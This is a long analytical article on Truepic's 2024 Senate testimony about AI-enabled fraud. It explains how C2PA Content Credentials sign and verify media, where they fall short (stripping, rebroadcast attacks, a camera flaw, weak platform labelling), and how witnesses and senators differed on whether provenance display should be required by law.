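# Truepic's 2024 Senate Commerce testimony on AI-generated content

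## The November 2024 hearing and how Content Credentials work

On 19 November 2024 Mounir Ibrahim of Truepic, a company that sells tools for authenticating images, testified to a US Senate subcommittee about fraud that uses artificial intelligence. He recommended Content Credentials, which are signed records attached to a photo, video or sound recording. They show where the file came from and what has happened to it since. The general term for such information is content provenance.

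The hearing arose from concern about synthetic media, which means images, video, audio or text that AI has made or substantially altered. Much of it is harmless, but by late 2024 criminals were using deepfakes, synthetic media that falsely depicts real people or events, to steal money and humiliate people.

### Truepic and Ibrahim

Truepic has worked on authenticity since 2015, according to Ibrahim (2023) in *U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*. The company sits on the steering committee of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), alongside Microsoft, Adobe, Google, OpenAI, the BBC and others. The coalition was formed in 2021 and publishes the open technical standard behind Content Credentials. People use "C2PA" for both the group and the standard. So Ibrahim was recommending a standard that his employer helps steer and builds its products on.

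He came to the company from the State Department. He was a Foreign Service officer at the US embassy in Damascus when the Arab Spring began, and he told a House subcommittee that he saw protesters there being beaten as they tried to film the violence on their phones (House Oversight Committee, *Advances in Deepfake Technology*, 2024). Later he advised two US ambassadors to the United Nations. Similar images from other conflicts reached the Security Council, and governments that wanted to discredit them called them fake. This tactic is called the liar's dividend, because liars can dismiss real recordings once everyone knows that recordings can be faked.

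He started with the problem of people refusing to believe genuine footage, which is nearly the reverse of the fraud the senators met to discuss. That may be why he puts so much emphasis on proving that real pictures are real. Truepic's camera software does this, and businesses including Equifax and Ford use it. A Ukrainian group documented damage to more than 600 cultural heritage sites with a version that Truepic and Microsoft set up.

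Ibrahim appeared in Congress twice in November 2023. He testified before the House on 8 November, and on 29 November he took part in the Senate's AI Insight Forum, which Majority Leader Chuck Schumer convened with three colleagues. He also submitted a written statement on transparency to the forum. Both times he argued for one open standard that any device or website could read, and asked the government to start using it for its own communications.

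### The hearing

The Senate Commerce Committee's Subcommittee on Consumer Protection, Product Safety, and Data Security held the 2024 hearing. John Hickenlooper, Democrat of Colorado, chaired it. Marsha Blackburn, Republican of Tennessee, was the ranking member, the most senior member from the minority party. The printed record, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Protecting Consumers from Artificial Intelligence Enabled Fraud and Scams* (2025), lists eight senators as present, though they came and went between votes and two joined by video.

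Hickenlooper opened with a poster of a young girl holding a dog after Hurricane Helene. The picture was AI-generated and labeled as such. He admitted that without the label, noticing the girl's misshapen left hand took training and a much closer look.

Ibrahim was one of four witnesses. Hany Farid, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, who studies digital forensics, described a finance worker in Hong Kong who paid out $25 million after a video call with a deepfake of the company's chief financial officer. Justin Brookman, who directs technology policy at Consumer Reports, the product-testing organisation, spoke mostly about cheap voice cloning and how the Federal Trade Commission was too small to police it. Dorota Mani testified as a parent. Boys at her 14-year-old daughter's high school had used AI to make sexually explicit images of the girl and her classmates.

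In his written testimony, Ibrahim discussed only provenance, in which the device or program that makes a file describes it when the file is created. He left to Farid the topic of detection, which means determining from the content itself whether AI made it.

### Making and checking a credential

Version 2.3 of the C2PA technical specification (C2PA, 2026) gives the example of a photographer taking a picture with a camera that supports the standard. The camera's software writes a set of short statements, called assertions. These identify the camera, may give the time and place, and include a thumbnail. An AI image generator does much the same, but its "created" entry has a field marking the source as AI.

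Next, the software uses a hash to tie those statements to this particular picture. A hash is a short string of digits that a computer calculates from a file. A crude hash might add up the brightness of every pixel. It would detect a change to a single pixel, but not if a forger brightened one pixel and darkened another by the same amount. A cryptographic hash detects both. The same file always gives the same string, the slightest change gives a different one, and finding a second file that gives the same string is practically impossible. The software hashes the picture, skipping the space in the file where the record itself will sit, and stores the result as one more assertion.

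The software then lists every assertion with its hash and signs the list, known in the specification as the claim. Signing the list is enough to protect every assertion on it, because changing a word in an assertion changes its hash, which then no longer matches the signed list.

A digital signature depends on two mathematically linked keys. The signer keeps the private key secret and uses it to compute the signature, a string of digits, from the list. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the signature was made from that list with that private key, but can't use the public key to sign a different list.

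At this point, the signature shows only that the holder of a certain key signed the record. To identify the holder, a checker relies on a certificate authority, an organisation that verifies identities and issues certificates tying public keys to named holders. C2PA keeps a list of authorities whose certificates a checker can trust. C2PA notes in its explainer that the key belongs to the hardware or software that did the work, so the certificate usually doesn't name the photographer. The core standard leaves the identity of people to optional extensions.

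The software bundles the assertions, the claim and the signature into a Content Credential, called a manifest in the specification. It normally embeds this bundle in the image file.

A distribution platform, meaning any service that shows content to the public, can check a file's Content Credentials when someone uploads it. The platform's software tests the signature with the public key and looks up the certificate. It hashes each assertion again and compares the results with the signed list, then hashes the picture again and compares that with the stored hash. If everything matches, the platform can show a label or an icon that opens the record.

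Most pictures are edited after they are taken, and the standard allows for this. An editing program that supports the standard adds a new credential describing the edit and keeps the old one in the file. Software that later checks the file can test only the newest credential against the picture, because the earlier version of the picture is usually gone. For older credentials, it relies on the editing program's record of whether they were valid when it opened the file.

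### One ChatGPT image, three ways

*Protecting Consumers from Artificial Intelligence Enabled Fraud and Scams* (Ibrahim, 2024), filed with the subcommittee, includes among its exhibits a ChatGPT image with a Content Credential. Ibrahim described an arrangement in which ChatGPT's images carried a C2PA signature and Truepic ran the certificate authority behind it. Truepic vouched for the signer but did not inspect the images.

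Suppose a user asks ChatGPT for a photo of a flooded street, downloads the file and posts it unedited on LinkedIn. The hashes match, the signature is valid and the certificate traces back to Truepic's certificate authority, so LinkedIn can tell its members that AI made the image.

Suppose a prankster opens the file in an image editor that doesn't support the standard, changes the name on a street sign, and saves the file with the credential still inside. The signature on the claim is still valid because the claim hasn't changed. But the picture's hash no longer matches the one in the record, and the checker reports the mismatch. This doesn't show what changed or whether anyone meant harm, since shrinking the image would cause the same mismatch. If the prankster overwrites the stored hash to fit the new picture, that hash no longer matches the signed list. Signing everything again with another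 key produces a valid signature, but it is the prankster's, not OpenAI's, and a checker won't trust it unless a listed authority has certified that key.

The easiest way to remove a Content Credential is to take a screenshot. The phone or computer saves what is on the screen as a new file, which doesn't include the credential. A checker finds neither a credential nor a sign of tampering in the new file, so it reports nothing, as it would for a photo taken before credentials existed. Deleting the record from the original file has the same effect.

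Content Credentials are tamper-evident as long as the file still has its record. An image without one could be a fake whose record somebody stripped or a real photograph from an ordinary camera. C2PA's explainer gives an answer beginning with "Maybe" to the question of whether to distrust media that lack credentials.

### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature from a trusted signer shows that the picture and its record have not changed since the signing, and that the key belongs to the holder named on the certificate (assuming nobody has stolen it). It does not show that the record is true. A camera set to the wrong date will sign the wrong date. A staged scene can get a valid signature, and so can a photograph of a screen showing a deepfake (a rebroadcast attack), unless the camera maker has taken precautions against it. C2PA (2025) acknowledges in a white paper that the credentials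 show only whether the provenance data are well formed and intact, not whether they are true.

A signer may vouch for only some of the information in a signed file. The specification gives the example of a GPS location. If the location is in the photo's ordinary metadata (the descriptive data that cameras attach to files), the hash may protect it from later changes, but the signer takes no responsibility for its accuracy. The signer does take responsibility if the location is among the assertions that the signer created. A reader who sees "signed" and a place name on the same panel could easily miss the difference.

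The ChatGPT label is one of the stronger uses of the system because OpenAI knows that its own software made the image and has no obvious motive to label it falsely. A camera can establish much less about the scene in front of it. Ibrahim told the senators that credentials are not "blind stamps of trust", and in 2023 he compared them to nutrition labels on food. Some researchers doubt that the standard is ready for even this more modest role. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), a summary of a longer technical study, advises against relying on it for high-stakes uses such as journalism or legal evidence.

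### Getting a lost record back

The screenshot problem came up at the hearing when Hickenlooper asked Farid how to make watermarks and similar marks harder to remove. Farid answered that there are three techniques and none is enough alone.

One method is to attach metadata to the file. Farid called it "not the most resilient", because people can add or remove metadata, though he guessed that it would still catch the 10 percent or so of people who have never heard of it. A Content Credential is also metadata. Its signature stops a forger from passing off a record as OpenAI's, but doesn't stop anyone from deleting the record.

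Another is a watermark, a signal hidden in the content itself, for instance as tiny changes to the pixels that the eye does not notice. A watermark can survive the loss of the file's metadata, but a skilled attacker may be able to remove it. Some watermarks resist removal better than others.

Farid's remaining technique was to extract what he called a "digital signature" from the content and store it on a server. He meant a fingerprint, which is a compact description computed from the content that can link a copy back to its record, rather than the signature made with a private key. A fingerprint describes roughly what the picture looks like, so a smaller or re-saved copy gives the same fingerprint or a close one. A hash, by contrast, depends on the exact contents of the file and changes completely if one pixel does.

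To make recovery possible for the flooded street image, OpenAI would compute a fingerprint when ChatGPT makes the image and store it on a server with a copy of the credential. If somebody then posted a screenshot, the platform would find no credential, so it would compute a fingerprint from the screenshot and search the server for a match. If it found one, it would retrieve the stored credential and could show the AI label. A watermark can do the same job by carrying a reference to the stored record. C2PA includes both methods in its standard and calls a credential with such a backup "durable".

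Matching an image by its fingerprint or watermark is less certain than checking its cryptographic hash. C2PA's specification says that a fingerprint is not statistically unique, and it forbids using a fingerprint or a watermark in place of the hash. A match shows that the screenshot looks like an image with a known record, but someone could still have edited it, and the street sign could still have the prankster's name on it. That matters a great deal for a news photograph, but hardly at all for a label that says only "AI made this". The scheme also needs someone to run the server and platforms willing to search it. Farid thought the three techniques together would "lop off a nice chunk of the problem", but warned in the same answer that attackers can and will go after them.

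### Ibrahim on watermarks

A year earlier, in his November 2023 forum statement, Ibrahim had been much less enthusiastic about watermarks. He explained that a platform needs the right decoder to read one. If the company that made the watermark keeps the decoder private, the mark works well on its own service but is probably illegible everywhere else. If the company publishes the decoder, bad actors can study it and learn to remove the mark, or to add it to real pictures so that they pass for fakes. An open standard based on signatures avoids the problem with publishing, because showing people how to check a signature does not help them forge one.

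After the 2024 hearing, Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii sent Ibrahim written questions for the record, asking how confirming a file's source compares with labelling synthetic content. In his reply, printed in the committee's record, Ibrahim wrote that watermarks and fingerprints "can also play a vital role" and that the methods complement each other.

That is a change of emphasis more than a reversal. His complaint in 2023 was about watermarks "on their own", and he never said that they were useless as a supplement. The dilemma is also weaker when the watermark only points to a signed record. If a forger copied OpenAI's watermark onto a real photograph, it would lead the checker to the record of a different picture, and a thumbnail in that record could reveal the mismatch. C2PA also keeps a list of approved watermark and fingerprint methods, which should help one company's software recognise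 another's marks. Removal is still a problem because an attacker can use a published decoder to test altered copies until the watermark is gone, and Ibrahim's written answer does not address this.

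## Truepic's argument for Content Credentials and the objections to it

Ibrahim's case depends on four premises. The first is that people and businesses can no longer tell real from synthetic content. The second is that nobody can stop every faker, so honest sources need a way to identify themselves. The third is that a signed record helps whoever receives the file. The fourth is that enough device makers, AI companies and platforms will adopt the standard for those records to reach people. Truepic stands to profit if industry accepts these premises, though most of the evidence for and against them comes from outside the company.

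### Telling real from synthetic

Ibrahim's written testimony to the Senate Commerce Committee has three headline figures on deepfakes, and none of them measures whether people can recognise one.

The best of these figures comes from an academic survey of 16,000 people in ten countries, in which 2.2 percent said they had been targets of deepfake pornography and 1.8 percent said they had made or shared some. Farid cited the survey in his statement to the Senate Commerce Committee and called the result "surely a lower bound", since many victims may never find out. He may be right, but a few false answers can also inflate a rate this small. If one respondent in a hundred said yes by mistake or as a joke, those answers would account for nearly half of the 2.2 percent.

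The other figures are weaker. Ibrahim wrote that deepfake phishing scams had reportedly grown by 3,000 percent in a year, and deepfake incidents in financial technology by 700 percent. He linked to HackerNoon, a technology site, for the first figure and to the Wall Street Journal for the second. Both seem to come from companies that sell identity checks, Onfido and Sumsub, which count the fakes they catch among their own customers. Growth of 3,000 percent means 31 times as many, but Ibrahim gave no starting number. A vendor will also report more fakes if its detection improves. If Onfido is the source, "phishing" is also the wrong word, because Onfido counts attempts to pass an identity check.

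Farid had better evidence for this premise. In one study he cited, participants did no better than guessing at telling real faces from AI-generated ones, and training helped only slightly. In another, listeners mistook an AI clone of a voice for the real person 80 percent of the time. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026) reports that participants in a 2022 experiment by Farid and Sophie Nightingale also rated synthetic faces as more trustworthy than real ones.

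Software does better, but it isn't accurate enough to screen the internet. Farid told the senators to expect 90 to 95 percent accuracy "on a good day". Suppose a platform receives a million uploads, 1 percent of them fake, and its detector correctly classifies 95 percent of each kind. It catches 9,500 of the 10,000 fakes but also flags 49,500 real uploads, so more than four out of five flags are wrong. Speed is also a problem. Farid said experts can work out whether a file is fake if they have enough time, but he put the half-life of a social media post at 30 to 60 seconds.

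Newer reports are no more encouraging. The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) describes commercial detection tools as unreliable. In August 2026 Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, found detectors for six of thirteen companies and fooled all but one of the detectors. Trying to fool a detector is a harder test than the one Farid had in mind, but fraudsters also try to fool them.

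The premise therefore holds for ordinary people scrolling through a feed, but it is slightly too strong for firms, because a bank or an insurer can take its time, hire an analyst or call the customer.

### Letting honest sources identify themselves

Ibrahim told Blackburn that nobody will stop all bad actors, because they use open-source AI models that are "ungovernable". He proposed helping the people who want to be transparent. He said platforms could show those people's content more prominently without suppressing anything else.

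Farid agreed with much of this. In the Senate Commerce Committee's record, he describes signing content at creation as the only tool that works today at the scale of the internet, with its billions of uploads a day. He was not promoting his own product, since the company he co-founded sells deepfake detection. Checking a signature is a fixed calculation, whereas a detector has to estimate whether each file is fake, but the calculation only works on files that have a signature.

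Farid warned at the hearing that the approach was "not bulletproof", and in his written answers he called labelling "necessary but not sufficient". He said responsible companies would add credentials but many other services would not, so labels could give people a false sense of security. He knew of no good way to label the output of open-source generators.

*From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) extends the objection. Anyone can delete a credential before posting a fake. To deter that, a platform would have to treat a missing credential as suspicious, which is only fair if nearly all content has one, including real photographs. But Ibrahim wrote in his 2023 statement that credentials should not be the default for authentic photos, and he told Senator Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico the same thing at the hearing. As long as honest photographers can leave credentials off, viewers can infer almost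 nothing from a missing one.

Privacy was a good reason for him to want the choice. *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* (Masnick, 2026) retells a scenario from WITNESS, a human rights group that Ibrahim had listed as a member of the C2PA coalition. In the scenario, a documentary filmmaker wants to pass footage of corporate wrongdoing to reporters anonymously. Her editing software supports C2PA, and she entered her name, email address and country when she installed it, so her footage could now identify her.

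The objections leave intact the more modest premise that a source can make its content recognizable if it wants to. Government Communications' *Content Credentials* (2026) announced a trial on some of the British government's own material in October 2026, much as Ibrahim had urged American agencies to do three years earlier. People who find the credential can confirm that a video came from the government, but a missing credential won't help them recognize a fake unless they already know to expect one.

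### Business customers

Ibrahim gives two groups of examples of who benefits from a signed record, and the business examples are much stronger. Equifax, TransUnion and Dun & Bradstreet use Truepic's technology to check that the businesses buying credit reports are genuine. Insurers, including USAA and Jewelers Mutual, use it for claims and underwriting.

When a driver claims for hail damage, the insurer can ask for photos taken in a particular app, which signs each picture at capture and sends it straight to the insurer. The photos don't pass through a social network that could strip the credential. Because every photo from the app should have a credential, the insurer can refuse any that arrives without one. Only a few trained employees need to understand what the credential does and doesn't prove.

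These advantages come from controlling the whole route from camera to recipient. An insurer could get most of them with a private format that nobody else could read, so the business uses are little evidence of whether an open standard will work on the public internet. Ibrahim also described Truepic's main product, Vision, as a platform that combines credentials with the company's own checks of authenticity. He gave the senators a list of customers but no figures on how much fraud they had prevented.

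### Rebroadcast attacks, audio and the Nikon flaw

One of those extra tests checks for rebroadcast attacks. In such an attack, a fraudster might photograph a monitor showing a fake picture of a damaged car to get a validly signed photo. Ibrahim wrote to Schatz that Truepic specialises in preventing this. It is possible with images because software can look for visual signs of a screen.

Recorded sound is harder to authenticate because a fraudster can play a cloned voice through a loudspeaker and record it on a trusted phone. Ibrahim told Luján that no technique detects this "at reasonable accuracy levels", so Truepic offers credentials for recorded audio only in closed systems, where a business treats the recording as one piece of evidence among several. Synthetic audio is easier because the program that generates it can mark it as synthetic from the start.

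This seriously limited what Ibrahim was offering the subcommittee, because much of the hearing was about criminals who clone a relative's voice and telephone for money. A grandparent who answers such a call has no file to check. When Senator Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota asked about these calls, Farid said that phone audio is too degraded for easy detection and that the burden should fall on the companies that sell voice cloning.

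A camera can also be made to sign an AI image without rebroadcasting, as a flaw in Nikon's Z6III showed in 2025. Nikon added C2PA support to the camera that August, as part of a service for media organisations and others who need a high level of trust, and had confirmed the flaw by 4 September. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can't Fully Solve the Z6 III's C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) recounts how Adam Horshack made an AI image of a pug flying a plane and encoded it in Nikon's raw file format. He then got it signed using the camera's multiple-exposure mode, which combines shots into one picture. The result was an exact digital copy of the AI image, so a rebroadcast test would not have detected a screen.

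Nikon suspended the service, but that only stopped new users from installing certificates. It then told customers that it would revoke all the certificates it had issued, according to a notice published in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice informing users*. Revoking them puts honest users' pictures in doubt along with the forgeries, because a certificate doesn't show which pictures came through the flaw. Even so, heise online's *Photo news* reported that some checking sites went on accepting the falsified images. This is an example of checkers disagreeing, and *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* lists agreement between them as an essential goal that the C2PA specification does not claim to meet.

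A flaw in one camera model doesn't invalidate the standard, since web browsers also rely on certificates that companies sometimes have to revoke. But a reader who sees a credential on a news photo has to trust that the manufacturer's cameras have no undiscovered flaw of this kind and that the check accounts for the known ones.

### What viewers make of a credential

Ibrahim's other examples involved public use of the credentials: ChatGPT images that platforms can label, signed video on YouTube, and Qualcomm phone chips that can sign both photographs and AI images. In these cases, a stranger has to notice the credential and interpret it correctly.

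In 2023, Truepic cited the main study of whether people do so as a starting point for research. In that study, *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions*, Feng, Ritchie and colleagues (2023) showed 595 people in the United States and Britain a mock Twitter feed. Each participant rated nine images and videos on a five-point scale for how much they trusted each one and how much they agreed with a claim about it. They then saw the same posts with an icon that opened a provenance record, and rated them again.

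Credentials worked best against composites, which combine two or more pictures to deceive. Belief in the false claims about them fell by 0.8 to 0.9 points. The results were less happy when the record itself had a problem. About half the participants saw a feed in which some records were complete, some were "incomplete" (somebody had edited the file in a program that doesn't support C2PA) and some were "invalid" (somebody had tampered with the record). In that feed, average ratings changed as follows:

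| Post and state of its record | Change in trust | Change in belief in the claim |
|---|---|---|
| True claim, complete record | +0.19 | +0.20 |
| True claim, incomplete record | −0.53 | −0.45 |
| True claim, invalid record | −1.14 | −1.24 |
| False claim, complete record | −0.15 | −0.25 |
| False claim, incomplete record | −0.66 | −0.86 |
| False claim, invalid record | −0.68 | −0.57 |

Participants mistook problems with a picture's record for problems with the picture itself. Honest posts with invalid records lost more trust than misleading posts did, whatever the state of the misleading posts' records. A record can be incomplete for innocent reasons, and incomplete records will be common as long as many editing programs don't support the standard. The researchers also compared one genuine news article across the two kinds of feed. Marking its record as incomplete reduced trust in it by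 an extra 0.48 points, so the choice of posts doesn't fully explain the effect.

Everyone in the experiment rated the posts twice, and every group saw credentials the second time, so some of the change may come from asking people to look again. Participants also saw an explanation of the icon first, which social media users generally won't.

Later research is mostly about simple "made with AI" labels. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) summarises several experiments on them. In one, labels generally reduced belief in AI-generated images. In another, they lowered trust in headlines, even true ones, because participants assumed AI had written the whole text. In a third, labels on articles had no significant effect on perceived accuracy, credibility or willingness to share.

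Together, the studies suggest that labels and credentials are better at making people doubt content than at making them believe it. That is useful against fraud but less encouraging for Ibrahim's original goal of getting people to believe genuine footage from places like Syria, since a complete record raised belief in a true post by about a fifth of a point.

### Adoption since the hearing

Ibrahim himself called adoption a challenge and said that credentials are easily lost on platforms that don't support them. But he expected the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) to approve the C2PA specification in 2025, and thought wider adoption would follow.

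It is unclear whether the approval came. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (October 2026) gives an ISO number for the file container that C2PA uses but describes C2PA itself only as an open specification from the coalition.

Camera and phone makers have made real but patchy progress in adopting Content Credentials. Leica sold the first consumer camera with credentials in October 2023. Sony followed in June 2025 with a system for press photographers. The encyclopedia article *Content Credentials* describes that system as limited at first to still images, high-end cameras and selected news agencies. Phones matter far more because they take about 90 percent of all digital photos, according to an estimate Ibrahim cited in 2023. Google built support into its Pixel 10 in August 2025, according to the marketing company Make Influence. Apple was still at the stage of "engaging with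 content authenticity efforts" in October 2026, according to a summary of PetaPixel's *Apple, Content Authenticity, and the War to Prove What’s Real* (2026).

AI generators are further along in adopting Content Credentials. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), a study of labelling under EU law, used test files from Adobe, CapCut, Gemini, Grok, OpenAI and Runway that all contained C2PA metadata.

The main weakness of Content Credentials is that platforms can remove them before viewers see them. In October 2025 The Washington Post made a video with OpenAI's Sora, confirmed that it had a Content Credential, and posted it on eight platforms. All eight stripped the credential. Only YouTube told viewers anything, in a description they had to click to open. The companies behind several of these platforms sit on the coalition's steering committee.

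Indicator published a larger test the same month, covering 516 posts of AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, about a third. Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own generators. Andy Parsons of Adobe, one of the people behind C2PA, told Indicator that many platforms read the credentials but sometimes keep the information for internal use.

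Indicator repeated the exercise in March 2026 with more than 200 new images and videos. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67 percent, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images and was the only platform that had not improved since October. TikTok has since taken a seat on the steering committee, as The News International's *TikTok joins C2PA as it expands AI content labeling* (2026) reported in July.

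These audits counted labels, which are easier to provide than the records Ibrahim described. A platform can read a credential at upload, add its own "AI" label and discard the credential. The viewer then has to trust the label and can't check who signed the file or what happened to it afterwards.

The IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, found that incompatible metadata was a major reason the March labels failed. OpenAI and Google both used C2PA, but in different versions, and Pinterest could read only OpenAI's. Meta marked its AI images with an older kind of metadata, which LinkedIn didn't check. LinkedIn therefore recognised everything from OpenAI and Google but nothing from Meta, which presumably explains its two-thirds result. In 2023 Ibrahim had told senators that the scheme depended on every system being able to read the same record, but more than two years later, companies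 that had promised to label AI content could not reliably read one another's labels.

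## How senators responded, and whether disclosure should be voluntary

No federal law required the companies in Indicator's tests to label anything. At the 2024 hearing, Senator Luján had asked Ibrahim whether showing people where content came from should stay voluntary. Ibrahim answered a different question, which is easy to do because "disclosure" can mean three things: a photographer attaching a credential to a photo, an AI company attaching one to the images its software makes, or a platform showing viewers the credential, in full or as a short label.

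Photographers can choose whether to attach a credential to a photo if the camera maker has built in the option. An AI company chooses for its users, so someone who asks ChatGPT for a picture gets the credential whether they want it or not. The platform decides what viewers see, and neither the photographer nor the AI company can overrule it.

A law could require any one of these without the others. Requiring credentials on photos would affect everyone with a camera, including people who have good reasons to stay anonymous. A rule about AI output or display would mainly affect companies.

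### Luján's question about display

Luján first asked whether the C2PA standard covered showing a file's origin in Spanish, which he said more than 43 million people in the United States speak at home. Ibrahim replied that the mechanism is "largely mathematical" and that the icon would look much the same in any language. He said the coalition was working on internationalisation and had held an event with the French government in Washington that October. But a Spanish speaker who doesn't read English would learn little from clicking the icon if the record it opens is in English, and Ibrahim did not say who should translate the text.

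Luján then said he understood the common position to be that display should remain voluntary, and asked whether Ibrahim agreed. "Yes, Senator, for authentic capture," Ibrahim replied, saying that people who take a picture with a phone should be free to leave the credentials off. With generative AI, he said, "the platforms themselves have the provenance worked in", and every output gets a credential as if on an assembly line.

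Both halves of that answer are about attaching credentials. The word "platform" may have caused some of the confusion, since Ibrahim used it for services like ChatGPT, while it is mostly social networks that decide whether to display credentials. His remarks about AI also described what some companies already did, and he did not say whether a law should require the rest to do the same. Luján moved on to scams against older people.

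### Blackburn, Hickenlooper and Sullivan

Blackburn asked Ibrahim what cooperation the United States needed with its allies, and said Europeans often brought up American reluctance to regulate. Ibrahim suggested starting with best practices that countries could share even if their laws differed, perhaps through the G7 or G20. He said the EU's AI Act "might go too far for the American audience", though he saw some overlap.

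The reply was "Excellent. Thank you, and I yield back." In the Senate Commerce Committee's printed record, this line appears under Brookman's name, but witnesses have no speaking time to yield. Hendrix's *Transcript* (2024), published by the news site Tech Policy Press, more plausibly attributes it to Blackburn. She may have liked the answer or may just have been polite.

Hickenlooper asked what incentives would get more companies to adopt labelling standards. Ibrahim said that insurers, warranty companies and firms that monitor supply chains were adopting provenance technology because they could no longer compete without it. He said that consumer services such as dating sites, home rental sites and marketplaces where people sell to each other were lagging, and had lacked financial incentives "or consequences".

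The difference makes economic sense because an insurer that pays a false claim loses its own money, but when a fraudster robs someone on a dating site, the user bears most of the loss. This is close to an argument for regulation, since Congress could impose consequences that the sites don't otherwise face. Ibrahim did not go that far. He noted that LinkedIn, Meta, YouTube and TikTok had begun to adopt the C2PA standard in the past year, and said that "much more could be done". Hickenlooper replied that the committee had to pay attention to this.

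Sullivan, a Republican from Alaska, asked all four witnesses who should be held responsible when AI causes harm: the AI company, the social network or the person behind the fake. He worried that spreading responsibility too thinly would deter nobody. Ibrahim pointed to social networks, where sextortion (blackmail using sexual images) was increasing. He thought it was critical to ask whether they were "doing everything they can from a technical perspective" and, if not, why not.

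Sullivan talked about prison sentences. Brookman said that anyone selling a product overwhelmingly likely to be used for harm should bear some responsibility. Farid wanted to hold people accountable along the whole chain, including the search engines that lead users to abusive tools and the card companies that process the payments.

Sullivan had also just heard from Mani about a Texas family that had spent eight months asking Snapchat to remove fake images of their daughter. Snapchat acted within 24 hours once Senator Ted Cruz got in touch. Mani said it shouldn't take a law to make platforms behave ethically. Sullivan answered, "I think with some of these companies they need a law." He meant a law on removing abusive images, but the same doubt about companies' goodwill applies to labels.

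### How much attention provenance got

Ibrahim got no other questions at the hearing. Klobuchar, Tammy Baldwin of Wisconsin and Edward Markey of Massachusetts questioned the other witnesses, mostly about intimate deepfakes, help for scam victims and the effects on minority communities. Senators later sent 27 written questions, all from Democrats. Farid received 11, Brookman ten and Ibrahim six.

Interest in provenance crossed party lines. Hickenlooper and Blackburn brought up the COPIED Act, a bipartisan bill that Blackburn co-wrote and that deals partly with content labels. But the Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn Fights to Protect Seniors from Skyrocketing Artificial Intelligence Scams* (2024), her own account of the hearing, is about older victims and the need for a privacy law. Apart from a closing mention of the COPIED Act, it has nothing on provenance and does not name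 Ibrahim. In the trade press, Andrews's *US Senate subcommittee ponders accountability for AI-assisted scams* also focused on other issues, covering liability, enforcement and privacy, and quoted Mani and Brookman.

### Ibrahim's written answers

Luján raised the issue of display again in writing, asking whether it should be voluntary for social media companies to show credential information. He clarified in a note that he was asking whether disclosure itself should be voluntary or mandatory, not whether companies should have to use C2PA's icon.

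Ibrahim wrote that it was "essential" for any distribution platform to relay these signals to its users. He said platforms should always make clear whether content came from AI or a camera, but could choose their own design and leave out the time, date or location where it was not relevant.

The answer covers in some detail what platforms should show, but not whether the law should require them to show it. "Essential" could mean a legal duty or just strong advice. The caution may be because Luján had asked for the views of both Truepic and C2PA. The coalition's steering committee included Google, which owns YouTube, so calling for mandatory display would have meant calling for regulation of one of its own members.

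Luján also asked what people should do on platforms that disclose nothing. Ibrahim recommended media literacy, reverse image searches and tools that read a photo's ordinary metadata, but warned that the results "should always be in question". This advice leaves consumers to do the checking, and Farid had already told the subcommittee that tips for spotting fakes go out of date within months.

Maria Cantwell of Washington, who chaired the full Commerce Committee, asked how Congress could encourage government and business to educate the public about AI fraud. Ibrahim made four suggestions:

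- funding for awareness campaigns in industries such as banking and insurance
- forums where companies share what works, modelled on the AI Insight Forums
- grants or tax incentives for companies that invest in fraud prevention
- money for federal agencies, such as the Small Business Administration and the disaster agency FEMA, to use the same technology

Ibrahim recommended the financial incentives as a way to act "without imposing new mandates or regulatory burdens". This was the closest he came to opposing mandates, though he was writing about fraud prevention in general, not what platforms display. The grants and agency contracts could bring Truepic customers, and they might well help a small insurer that can't afford better checks. But by his own account consumer platforms lacked a motive, and a grant is unlikely to provide one for a company the size of Meta.

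In his reply to Schatz that also covered watermarks, Ibrahim called authentication and labelling complementary and said that one credential can do both jobs. The credential becomes a form of disclosure when a platform displays its information or passes it through to the viewer. By that account, disclosure depends on display, the one act on which he had twice been asked about the law and had not answered.

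### Witnesses who supported mandates

Brookman got the same written question from Luján and answered it directly. Consumer Reports supported requiring platforms to give people access to provenance information and requiring AI generators to embed it in a standard form. It had not decided whether platforms should use C2PA's label.

| Act | Who decides | Ibrahim | Brookman | Farid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
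| Attaching a credential to a photo | Photographer, if the camera allows it | Should be voluntary | Wanted a system that also covers authentic content, but did not ask for compulsion | Did not ask for compulsion |
| Attaching one to AI output | AI company | Described it as built in; took no position on a law | Law should require it | Every AI service should do it; government could require AI labels |
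| Displaying it to viewers | Platform | "Essential"; took no position on a law | Law should require it | Platforms share responsibility; did not ask for a specific display law |

Farid's support was more tentative than Brookman's. He wrote to Schatz that the government could require labels on AI content "without passing judgement on the value of this content", and imagined that this would push companies in the right direction. He said many of the largest social media platforms were "noticeably absent" from the voluntary efforts. Mani also asked Congress to consider rules on labelling AI content, so Ibrahim was the only witness who did not suggest a legal requirement.

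Schatz made the clearest statement by any senator in favour of a mandate. In a question to Brookman, he wrote that a major way to rebuild trust was "to require platforms to show proof" of where content came from and how it was made. He did not ask Ibrahim whether platforms should have to do this. Schatz also worried that too much information would confuse people. Brookman replied that a label should show very little and let anyone who wants more click on it, as C2PA's does.

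### Objections to a mandate

Brookman himself raised the problem that scammers will ignore a labelling rule, strip out the data or switch to tools that don't comply. He said the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, opposes such rules for this reason. He replied that a rule still affects people who are afraid of breaking the law, and that once honest sources can reliably certify their content, platforms can put everyone else at a disadvantage. This argument is persuasive for a business or political campaign that is easy to identify and locate, but much less so for a fraudster abroad, who is already committing a more serious crime than leaving off a label.

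Open models make evasion easier, since people can run them on their own computers and remove the code that adds the credential. Farid wrote that society is "at the mercy of the lowest common denominator", because one company's careful release achieves little if another offers a similar tool without safeguards. A display rule avoids part of this problem by regulating the platform instead of the model. But the platform can only show what is in the file, look up a stored record, or rely on a detector's uncertain result.

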